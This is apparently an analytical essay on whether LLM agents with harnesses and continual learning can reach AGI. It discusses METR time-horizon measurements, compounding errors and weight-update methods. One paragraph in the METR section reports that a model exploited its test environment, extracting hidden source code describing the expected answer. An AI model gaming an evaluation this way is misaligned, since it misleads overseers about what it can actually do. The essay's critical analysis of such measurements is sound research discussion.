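DeepSeek has also used sparse attention, in which each token attends to only about 2,000 selected earlier tokens. This reduces computation but not storage, since any token might be selected later. Other designs reduce storage, but a fixed-size summary loses information as the text grows, and a layer that sees only the latest 1,024 tokens depends on the remaining layers for everything older.

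An employee who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day would process about 65,000 tokens daily, or some 16 million in a working year. Those would take 4 TB in the basic design and about 0.7 TB in the most compact one in the table. Either amount could be reasonable for a company that would otherwise pay a salary. Whether the model can *use* that much text is a harder problem, given GPT-5's low score for working memory on the ten-ability test.

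### Retrieval, notes and compaction

Because of these limits, harnesses keep most material outside the context and bring in pieces when they seem useful. In retrieval, a program cuts documents into passages and computes a vector for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then converts the model's query into a vector and returns the closest passages. Many coding agents instead search files for a word, as the shop agent did. Either way, the model has to know there is something to look for, whereas a colleague who remembers that the last change to the pricing code broke the tax report will mention it without being asked.

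An agent can also write notes to a file, recording what it has tried, what worked and what remains to be done. The harness loads the file at the start of the next session. Notes take little compute, people can read and correct them, and they still work when the model is replaced. They work well for facts and procedures ("restart the payment server after every change"). It is less clear whether they can capture the skill a person gains from doing something a thousand times, and storing that skill may require changing the model's weights.

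When the context is nearly full, the harness can use compaction, which means it has the model summarise the work so far and then replaces the full record with that summary. If the owner says at turn 40 that nobody may change the invoice numbers, but the summary at turn 480 leaves this out, the agent may change them at turn 600 without any sign that something is wrong. A well-designed harness keeps the full record on disk, but the agent will only consult it if something in the summary gives it a reason to.

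### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks from 2023 onwards that LLMs must fail at long outputs because their errors add up. If each step has a probability $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, and nothing puts a wrong step right, the probability that all $n$ steps are right is

$$P=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is 0.004%. LeCun had tokens in mind, but the formula works equally well for an agent's turns.

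The usual reply is that agents notice mistakes, as when the shop agent's test fails and it tries something else. If an agent catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, its effective error rate falls to $\varepsilon(1-c)$. With nine errors in ten repaired, its chance of completing the 100 steps is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%.

This is a good reply to the claim that long tasks are impossible, but length still matters. At 1,000 steps, the agent that catches nine in ten errors is back at 37%. Catching 90% of errors lets it work ten times as long at the same reliability, and another tenfold increase would require catching 99%. How many errors an agent catches also depends on the work. A misread instruction doesn't produce an error message the way a program crash does, and a model that misread it once may well misread it again when it checks its own work.

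The formula also assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that failures are random. Measurements of real agents can test both assumptions.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit research institute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which each model is predicted to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

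The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and an automatic check of the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

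Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $p(t)$ is the agent's probability of success, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p(t)=0.8$ gives an 80% horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. On the new tasks, an early version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The 50% horizon of the leading models since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite had given 165 days for the same period, so the choice of tasks matters quite a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which read METR's data file in October 2026, gives a current estimate of 129 days (104 to 158) and these horizons for recent models. The last two columns are calculated from them:

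| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon as share of 50% | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min (21–105) | 17% | 1.6 h |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min (32–132) | 19% | 1.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min (27–170) | 10% | 3.9 h |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min (52–159) | 23% | 2.1 h |
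| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min (24–109) | 16% | 1.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) | 18% | 5.6 h |

The newest model in the table is from April 2026, so it says nothing direct about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, including the figure for Mythos. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the suite that take at least 8 hours, and used estimates for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the original suite for having only 14 tasks that take between one and four hours, the range where the leading models advanced in 2025.

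A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. In a statistical review, METR (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public texts were left out. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop is ordinary noise, because the model did very well on a handful of public optimisation problems. The human times are also noisy, with about 80% of single attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's presumed true length. Correcting for this might lower the longest 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

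Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest seems the most relevant to AGI, because a model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but even that figure has an uncertainty interval of 5 to 40 hours.

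A hundredfold change is much larger than any of these errors, so the evidence for a fast rise since 2023 is strong. But there is only weak evidence about how capable the best models are today. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" early in the year.

### Is the failure rate constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's results that is close to LeCun's formula. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

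$$p(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. Under the same model, setting $p=0.8$ gives $t=h\log_2 1.25$, so any agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's figures.

The 80% horizon is shorter than predicted for all six models in the table. It is between 10% and 23% of the 50% horizon, compared with a predicted 32%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the prediction was almost four hours and the result was 70 minutes. Each individual comparison is uncertain, because for four of the six models the predicted value still lies inside METR's interval for the 80% horizon. METR's curve also exaggerates the gap somewhat. Hamilton (2026) objects that a logistic fit forces the error rate on very short tasks towards zero, when even the best systems sometimes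 fail at easy tasks. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR's review changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The 80% horizon was then roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the predicted 32% but still below it.

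Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after seeing Hamilton's analysis. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

$$p(t)=e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the time scale. With $k=1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it declines as the task goes on. In Hamilton's fits, $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model and mostly around 0.6. At $k=0.6$, the 80% horizon should be $0.32^{1/0.6}$, or about 0.15, times the 50% horizon, which is close to what METR found. For people, $k$ was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

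This curve may mean that agents become more reliable as they settle into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce it too. If an agent always succeeded at half the tasks of a given length and always failed at the other half, it would score 50% even though chance played no part. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

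I think this is the most important result for the compounding argument. Many of GPT-5's failures happened on every attempt, so they were not slips that built up over a long task. Retries and votes can deal with slips, but they do little for a task that the model cannot do at all or always misunderstands.

Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their predictions for very reliable work differ greatly. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's predicts. A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon study says in METR (2026) that measuring the 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths. Nobody has such a suite, although some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

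### Teams of agents

The suite's longest tasks take people less than 30 hours, but teams of agents have worked on much larger projects. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a team of agents wrote under human direction. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Agents did that work too, directed by the company's staff. A team led by Georges Gonthier had needed six years, until 2012, to formalise one part of the classification, the odd order theorem.

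These projects show that a harness can coordinate more work than any context window could hold. They also had nearly ideal conditions. Mathematicians had already found the proofs, so the agents had a plan to follow, though they had to fill its gaps. A large proof divides into lemmas with exact statements, and an agent can work on one lemma while knowing little about the others. The proof checker rejects every invalid step, so in the compounding formula the share $c$ of logical errors caught is practically 100%, and the length of the proof hardly matters. The checker cannot catch a definition or theorem that someone has stated wrongly, which is one reason such a project still needs people who know the mathematics.

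METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Formalising a large proof falls between the two. The lemmas depend on one another, and a bad early choice of definitions can cause problems in hundreds of places, but most of the work can still be divided among workers.

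Most organisations have no equivalent of a proof checker. If twelve agents plan a product launch and one misjudges what customers want, the other eleven may build on the mistake for weeks. More agents can help by criticising each other's work, but copies of one model tend to miss the same errors.

### Is a harness enough?

The case for this approach is stronger than it looked in 2023. An agent with fixed weights can now do many tasks that take a skilled person a day, and a team of agents can finish a project that would take people years. An agent that learned a job by keeping notes would also meet the working standard for AGI. People depend on notes, manuals and colleagues too, and an accountant can be competent and still look up the tax code. On this view, the remaining work is to write better notes, search them better and train models to do both. Reinforcement learning can reward an agent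 for notes that help it later.

But progress so far has come mainly from better models, not better harnesses. METR measures models in fairly simple harnesses, and the horizon still rose about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When METR moved its tests to different software in January, the results hardly changed. A correction in *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR also tried Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own commercial harness, and found no significant difference. These tests may understate the benefits of a good memory, because their tasks are self-contained and fit in a context window. The voting harness that solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi also shows that the surrounding software can matter enormously when the procedure is known. Still, these results give little support to the idea that a frozen December 2026 model will become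 AGI through better software alone. They fit the scaling-only answer better, with the harness as a necessary but fairly ordinary part.

A more serious objection is that the horizon measures work that needs no background knowledge, which is why METR compares its agents to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced employee often does the same work much faster, having spent months learning how the company's systems behave and whom to ask. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In a follow-up study, horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen, though newer models are much better at that.

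None of METR's tasks involves a continuing exchange with a person, so the METR author sees no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could describe an agent that works for three years with a manager's normal feedback, or one that needs no manager at all. The tasks therefore don't show whether an agent can learn a job. A useful test would put an agent with fixed weights into the same job for six months, let it keep whatever notes it liked, and compare its work in the first and last months. A person improves a great deal in that time. If the agent improved about as much, its notes would be serving as long-term memory, and GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage would matter much less. If it stopped improving after a week or two, better notes would probably not be enough.

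## Learning after release: updating the weights from experience

An agent can read its notes to find out what happened last week, but its weights don't change after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that many researchers see this lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to AGI, and perhaps the biggest.

### The case that AGI has to learn on the job

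The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of this case with an analogy in June 2025. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student got one try, and the teacher then sent her home and wrote up her mistakes for the next student, who had never held a saxophone. Even as the notes improved, nobody would learn to play. Patel thinks people have to teach LLMs to do a job in roughly this way.

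Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also points out that AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this advance training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, since people don't rehearse every program before they start work, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He also describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model for that would be easy. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, as would each of the hundred other small judgements in a working day.

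Patel's macrophage example is a better argument than the spending on training, because a company that expected on-the-job learning in 2029 would still pay for Excel training in 2026 and sell the result in the meantime. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train common tools into a model once, but says this doesn't cover what is specific to a workplace. He expected laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes the end of 2032.

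Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a deeper objection on Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that a network that predicts text learns what a person would say next, and nothing that happens afterwards corrects it. For Sutton, a learner has a goal, acts, observes the consequences and adjusts throughout its existence. Animals learn this way with hardly any examples of correct behaviour to copy. He and David Silver also argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the supply of human text is limited, while an agent's own experience grows richer as the agent improves.

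Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards meets part of this objection, because the model acts and its weights are updated according to the result, such as whether its code passes the tests. But this happens before release, on prepared tasks. The method also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and LLMs can do so because of pretraining. That is a reason to keep pretraining, which Sutton would drop. His view is a replacement answer, while Patel's is compatible with the extension answer, since he doesn't say that the missing ability needs a different core.

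### Could notes and frequent retraining be enough?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that "the path to continual learning is more context and more horsepower". If a system finds and reads everything relevant before each task, its users may not be able to tell that it hasn't learned. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* also argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It adds that a day's work yields so little useful data that training on it either barely changes the model or damages it.

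In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with 9 billion weights could learn from experience on four series of related tasks: repairing one code library, managing files through an app, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and fixing queries to a financial database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Updating a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning raised this to 37.0%. Replaying earlier attempts in the context instead, with the weights frozen, raised it to 49.4%, and doing both raised it to 51.6%.

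Keeping earlier attempts in context therefore worked much better than updating the weights, at least over series of 21 to 44 tasks. But agents with earlier attempts in view stopped looking up things they already knew, which saved time, and also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running a single query. Adding reinforcement learning brought the queries back. On the database series, the longest of the four, weight updates alone did about as well as the best form of replay (33.1% against 32.7%). This may hint that weight updates catch up as experience accumulates, though the difference is well within the margin of error.

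New written instructions can also displace earlier ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on a model that had to learn tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method rewrote the model's instructions based on its mistakes. It improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage.

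The other reply to Patel is that developers can retrain often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor does this. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

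This is real learning from experience after release, but every user gets the same weights. If ten thousand programmers run into the same problem, their sessions can shift the model. One company's discovery that a change to its pricing code breaks its tax report is too rare to have that effect, and the company may not want to share it. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* also argues that adding successful sessions to a monthly release is not continual learning. A commenter on Patel's essay proposed considering all the copies of a model together instead. Tens of thousands of copies could notice that they lack a skill, build practice environments for it and train on them. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn the job sooner. The commenter noted that this approach has a limit, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars.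 Many ordinary jobs have a milder form of this problem, since a company reorganises its warehouse only once.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

Training a model on each customer's experience would be simple if neural networks didn't lose old abilities when they learn new ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. Suppose a shop predicts delivery times with

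$$\text{days}=w_1+w_2\,d$$

where $d$ is 1 for a domestic order and 0 for a foreign one. The shop has only sold at home so far, where delivery takes two days, and training has arrived at $w_1=1$ and $w_2=1$. It then starts selling abroad, where delivery takes six days, and trains the network on foreign orders alone. With $d=0$ the second weight has no effect on the prediction, so training changes only the first, until $w_1=6$. Foreign predictions are now correct, but the network predicts seven days for a domestic order. The weights $w_1=6$ and $w_2=-4$ would be right for both. Training didn't find them because no domestic order was there to show the mistake.

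An LLM has billions of weights, and each takes part in many abilities, so the same thing can happen all over the network. To measure the damage, researchers train a network on $K$ tasks in turn and then test it again on the earlier ones, as in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. If $s_k$ is the score on task $k$ straight after the network has learned it, and $e_k$ is its score on the same task at the end of the series, the average change in the earlier tasks is

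$$B=\frac{(e_1-s_1)+(e_2-s_2)+\dots+(e_{K-1}-s_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

Researchers call $B$ backward transfer. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means later learning improved earlier skills, as learning algebra can improve a person's arithmetic.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the shop alternates domestic and foreign orders, training reaches 6 and −4. Replay works for LLMs too. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one group that continued the pretraining of models with up to 10 billion weights on new text. Mixing in a small share of the original text kept the loss of old abilities close to negligible. But replay requires access to old data, and somebody has to choose what to replay as the list of skills grows.

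Another remedy discourages changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, trains on a new task $B$ after an old task $A$ with the loss

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta^{*}_{A,i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect what the model learned on the old task. The importance $F_i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the old task's answers with respect to weight $i$. The more strongly a weight affected those answers, the larger the penalty for changing it.

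In the delivery network, both weights have an importance of 1. With $\lambda=1$ and half the squared error as the loss, training on foreign orders now stops at $w_1=3.5$ and $w_2=1$. The predictions are 3.5 days abroad and 4.5 at home, each wrong by 2.5 days. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it penalizes raising $w_1$ by five and lowering $w_2$ by five, even though this would leave domestic predictions unchanged. It works better in a large network where the old task left many weights nearly unused, but few such weights remain after many tasks.

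Small adapters leave the old weights alone. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common kind, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, $B$ and $A$ together contain 262,144, or 1.6% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but the model can still forget while the adapter is in use. A company with five hundred adapters also needs a way to choose among them and combine what they contain. The news site Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but won't turn the book into a motorcycle manual.

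### Do larger models forget less?

Much of the research on forgetting used small networks that started from random weights. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has since become a smaller problem. Developers already train LLMs in successive stages on very different material, and the resulting chatbots work, so each stage can't be wiping out the one before. In wide networks, different tasks require weight changes that overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with size. When a network fails at an old task, its earlier layers often still contain the relevant knowledge, and retraining the last layer restores the skill.

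In contrast, Hou and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs lost knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as instruction training went on, with greater losses as model size rose from 1 to 7 billion weights. This may be partly because the larger models started with more ability. The survey also cites evidence that some of the apparent loss is only a disruption in how the models answer, which freezing the lowest layers largely prevents. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training on answers from elsewhere, because it keeps the model closer to its existing behavior.

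I think the argument from training stages shows that careful engineers can teach a large network new things without ruining it. But they choose the mixture of data and test the result before anyone uses it, while an agent on the job has to learn from whatever happens that day. Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can lose its ability to learn. In 2024 Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Common techniques such as normalisation and keeping weights small reduce this effect.

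Protecting old knowledge can make it harder to replace outdated facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests eight methods, including self-distillation, in which the model from the previous stage acts as a teacher and pulls the new one towards its old answers. Only self-distillation finished the three-subject series with every score at or above its starting level. But methods of this kind had trouble replacing facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Online reinforcement learning adapted best to those changes, although noisy rewards easily disrupted it. No single update rule did well at both the three-subject series and the Wikipedia task.

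### Networks that learn while they read

Since late 2024, researchers have built several designs that update a model's weights from experience after training ends. The table compares designs that change the weights as the network processes input (test-time training, Titans and Nested Learning) with designs in which the model generates the material for the update or the update itself (SEAL and self-rewriting).

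| Design | What changes | When | Signal | Largest model in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on long texts | Some of the ordinary weights | After each stretch of text | Error in predicting the next token | 3 billion weights |
| Titans | A small memory network | As the text comes in | Error in recalling a value from its key | 760 million |
| Nested Learning | A chain of blocks, each at its own pace | After a set number of tokens | Training signal accumulated over those tokens | 8 billion |
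| SEAL | An adapter | After a new passage or task | Text the model wrote for its own training | 7 billion |
| Self-rewriting | Whichever weights the model picks | In a separate session | Graded answers to practice problems | 27 billion |

Test-time training is the simplest of these. The network reads part of a document, takes a small training step that improves its predictions of that part, and continues. This puts some of what it has read into its weights, so it doesn't need an ever-growing store of keys and values. Tandon and colleagues reported in late 2025 that a model with 3 billion weights made as good use of 128,000-token texts as a transformer with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text.

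The method can also prepare a model for a single problem. In 2024 Akyürek and colleagues trained an adapter for each puzzle in ARC, an older set of grid puzzles from the same family as ARC-AGI-3, using the puzzle's few examples and altered copies of them. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the puzzles this way. But most such systems then reset the weights, as Mirtaheri and colleagues note, so what they learn from one problem doesn't help with the next. In the three-subject comparison, the performance of a version that reset its weights between inputs stayed roughly flat.

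Titans, from Google Research, adds a separate memory network $M$ whose weights keep changing during use. For each token the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as attention does, and measures how badly the memory recalls the one from the other:

$$\ell_t=\left\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\right\rVert^2$$

It then updates the memory's weights in two steps:

$$S_t=\eta_t S_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell_t,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

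The slope $\nabla\ell_t$ measures surprise. If the memory already returns the right value, the slope is zero and the token adds nothing new. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries some of the surprise forward, so the tokens that follow an unexpected event also affect the memory. The step size is $\theta_t$ (which here doesn't stand for the model's weights), and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory fades. The model learns how to set $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ for each token during ordinary training beforehand. To recall something, the model sends a query through the memory network without changing the network.

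According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post that reviews this work, Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on questions that combine facts scattered over a million tokens, after fine-tuning for that test. On ordinary language tests, it was about as good as a strong transformer. Its memory has a fixed size, so the compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the memory has to lose some information as more comes in. These tests also measure recall from one long text, not improvement at a job.

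Nested Learning, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, starts from the observation that a released transformer adapts immediately through its attention but never updates its weights. Hope, their model based on this idea, has a chain of blocks that update at intermediate speeds. One block might update every few hundred tokens and the next every few thousand, with each block's weights staying fixed between updates. The fast blocks pick up new material, and the slow ones are meant to learn patterns that persist.

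The most interesting test of Nested Learning used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written text. A model with 8 billion weights had to learn to translate both, one after the other, from material in its context. The ordinary version lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. With three levels of these blocks, the model scored nearly as well as it had with one language alone, but the researchers first had to train the altered model on another 15 billion tokens. When they trained Hope from scratch without attention, transformers were still better at picking out exact details.

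Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". People still had to feed it neatly packaged data. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) gives three conditions for learning without such help: nobody tells the system which task it is doing or when the task changes, nothing resets it or undoes the results of its actions, and it learns throughout. The Manchu test was far from meeting these conditions, all of which are present in an ordinary first week at work.

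### Models that edit themselves

SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT published in 2025, trains a model to write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which can be a list of the passage's implications or instructions for training. A program uses the self-edit to train an adapter, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the answers have improved, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar self-edits.

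In one test, a model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of such questions correctly before this training. Training on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Training on SEAL's notes raised it to 47.0%, slightly more than training on notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Testing each set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required a separate small training run.

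In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, a public Chinese model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights through a programming session. The software blocked all ordinary training. The model first got a report on its performance on practice math problems. It could then read its weights and internal vectors, write code to change them, and compare the edited model with the original on the same problems. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit once on problems reserved for that test, and the model then decided whether to keep it.

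In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It only added 0.5 to a number called the time-step bias in every layer that uses a simplified form of attention. The original model often ran out of its 16,384 tokens before it finished an answer, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens, but the model hadn't learned any new mathematics.

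The result is striking because a language model diagnosed and corrected a fault in itself. In another experiment, the same model repaired a copy that the researchers had damaged with random numbers, raising the copy's score on image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although it had tested the repair only on text. This is a more limited result as continual learning, because every session began from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. The gain came from stopping in time, and Fan and colleagues didn't show a model storing a new fact or learning a new trade. The gain also depended on practice problems with known answers, which most jobs don't supply. Size mattered a great deal, since the version with 2 billion weights made no edit and the versions with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. If that trend continues, much larger models could be better at editing themselves, but nobody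 has shown this yet.

All five designs keep neural networks trained by predicting text, and most attach to an existing transformer. This supports the view that today's models need to be extended rather than replaced. But so far each design has shown only part of the ability to learn from experience after release, on a fairly small model, and none has learned a job.

### Does AGI need a separate memory for events?

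The human brain has more than one learning system. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an event after a single exposure, while the cortex learns slowly from many exposures. According to a well-known theory, the hippocampus later replays its new memories to the cortex mixed with older ones, which prevents the kind of forgetting that occurred in the delivery network.

Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a major machine-learning conference, argues that LLMs have only slow, implicit memory, the kind that holds habits and skills, and lack explicit memory, which holds facts and events. Park classes their learning as implicit because the weights change gradually over many examples, each memory is spread across much of the network, errors drive the changes, and a prompt triggers a response without bringing back any particular past event. Explicit memory relies on the hippocampus,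 where a few cells represent each event. This keeps similar events apart and lets a fragment restore the whole, as the word "summer" may bring back a beach. Park concludes that long-term planning, metacognition and symbolic reasoning depend on explicit memory and can't come from statistical learning alone. On this view, an LLM multiplying 17 by 6 resembles someone who moves the beads of an abacus correctly without knowing what numbers are.

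The claim about reasoning looks too strong now that LLMs prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One of Park's own sources is also evidence against Park's argument. In 1997, Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus. They could hardly remember the events of their day, but they had learned to speak and read and had a fair amount of general knowledge, so people can learn a lot without normal memory for events. However, the three could not manage daily life alone, which fits the narrower claim that an independent worker needs such a memory.

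It is also debatable whether LLMs lack a counterpart to the hippocampus. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, compares the weights to the cortex and retrieval from stored documents to the hippocampus. A model can use a fact after one exposure if the fact is in its context, and a search can find it again a month later. Present systems mostly lack a step that moves stored facts into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes two possibilities. An agent could write notes, retrieve them when needed and occasionally train on them, and that might be enough. Or the sharp line between context and weights might have to disappear, since brains learn on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. The first approach needs only existing parts, and Nested Learning attempts something close to the second.

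### What has reached users, and what stands in the way

Companies have adopted the less expensive forms of continual learning first. Chatbots store notes about their users, and cloud services let companies train adapters on their own data. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on some form of continual learning. It finds that stored memories and revised instructions are arriving well before regular weight updates, because people can read, approve and undo them. Cursor's five-hour cycle goes furthest among these examples, but the company was still only exploring versions for particular organisations when it described the method. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. By early December, no leading laboratory appeared to have released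 a model that updates its own weights for each user.

Serving costs are one reason. A chip has to read the model's weights for every token it produces, but users who share the weights can also share each reading. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 54 GB, which an Nvidia B200 reads in about 7 milliseconds. If 64 users each had their own version, the chip would need 64 readings, or 0.43 seconds per token, and it has room for only three copies. Adapters avoid most of this cost because they are small, but designs like Hope can change nearly all of their weights. The expense rules out a personal model for every free chatbot account. It matters less for AGI as a worker, because all of a company's agents could share one updated copy, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that companies pay over $200,000 a year for one senior engineer.

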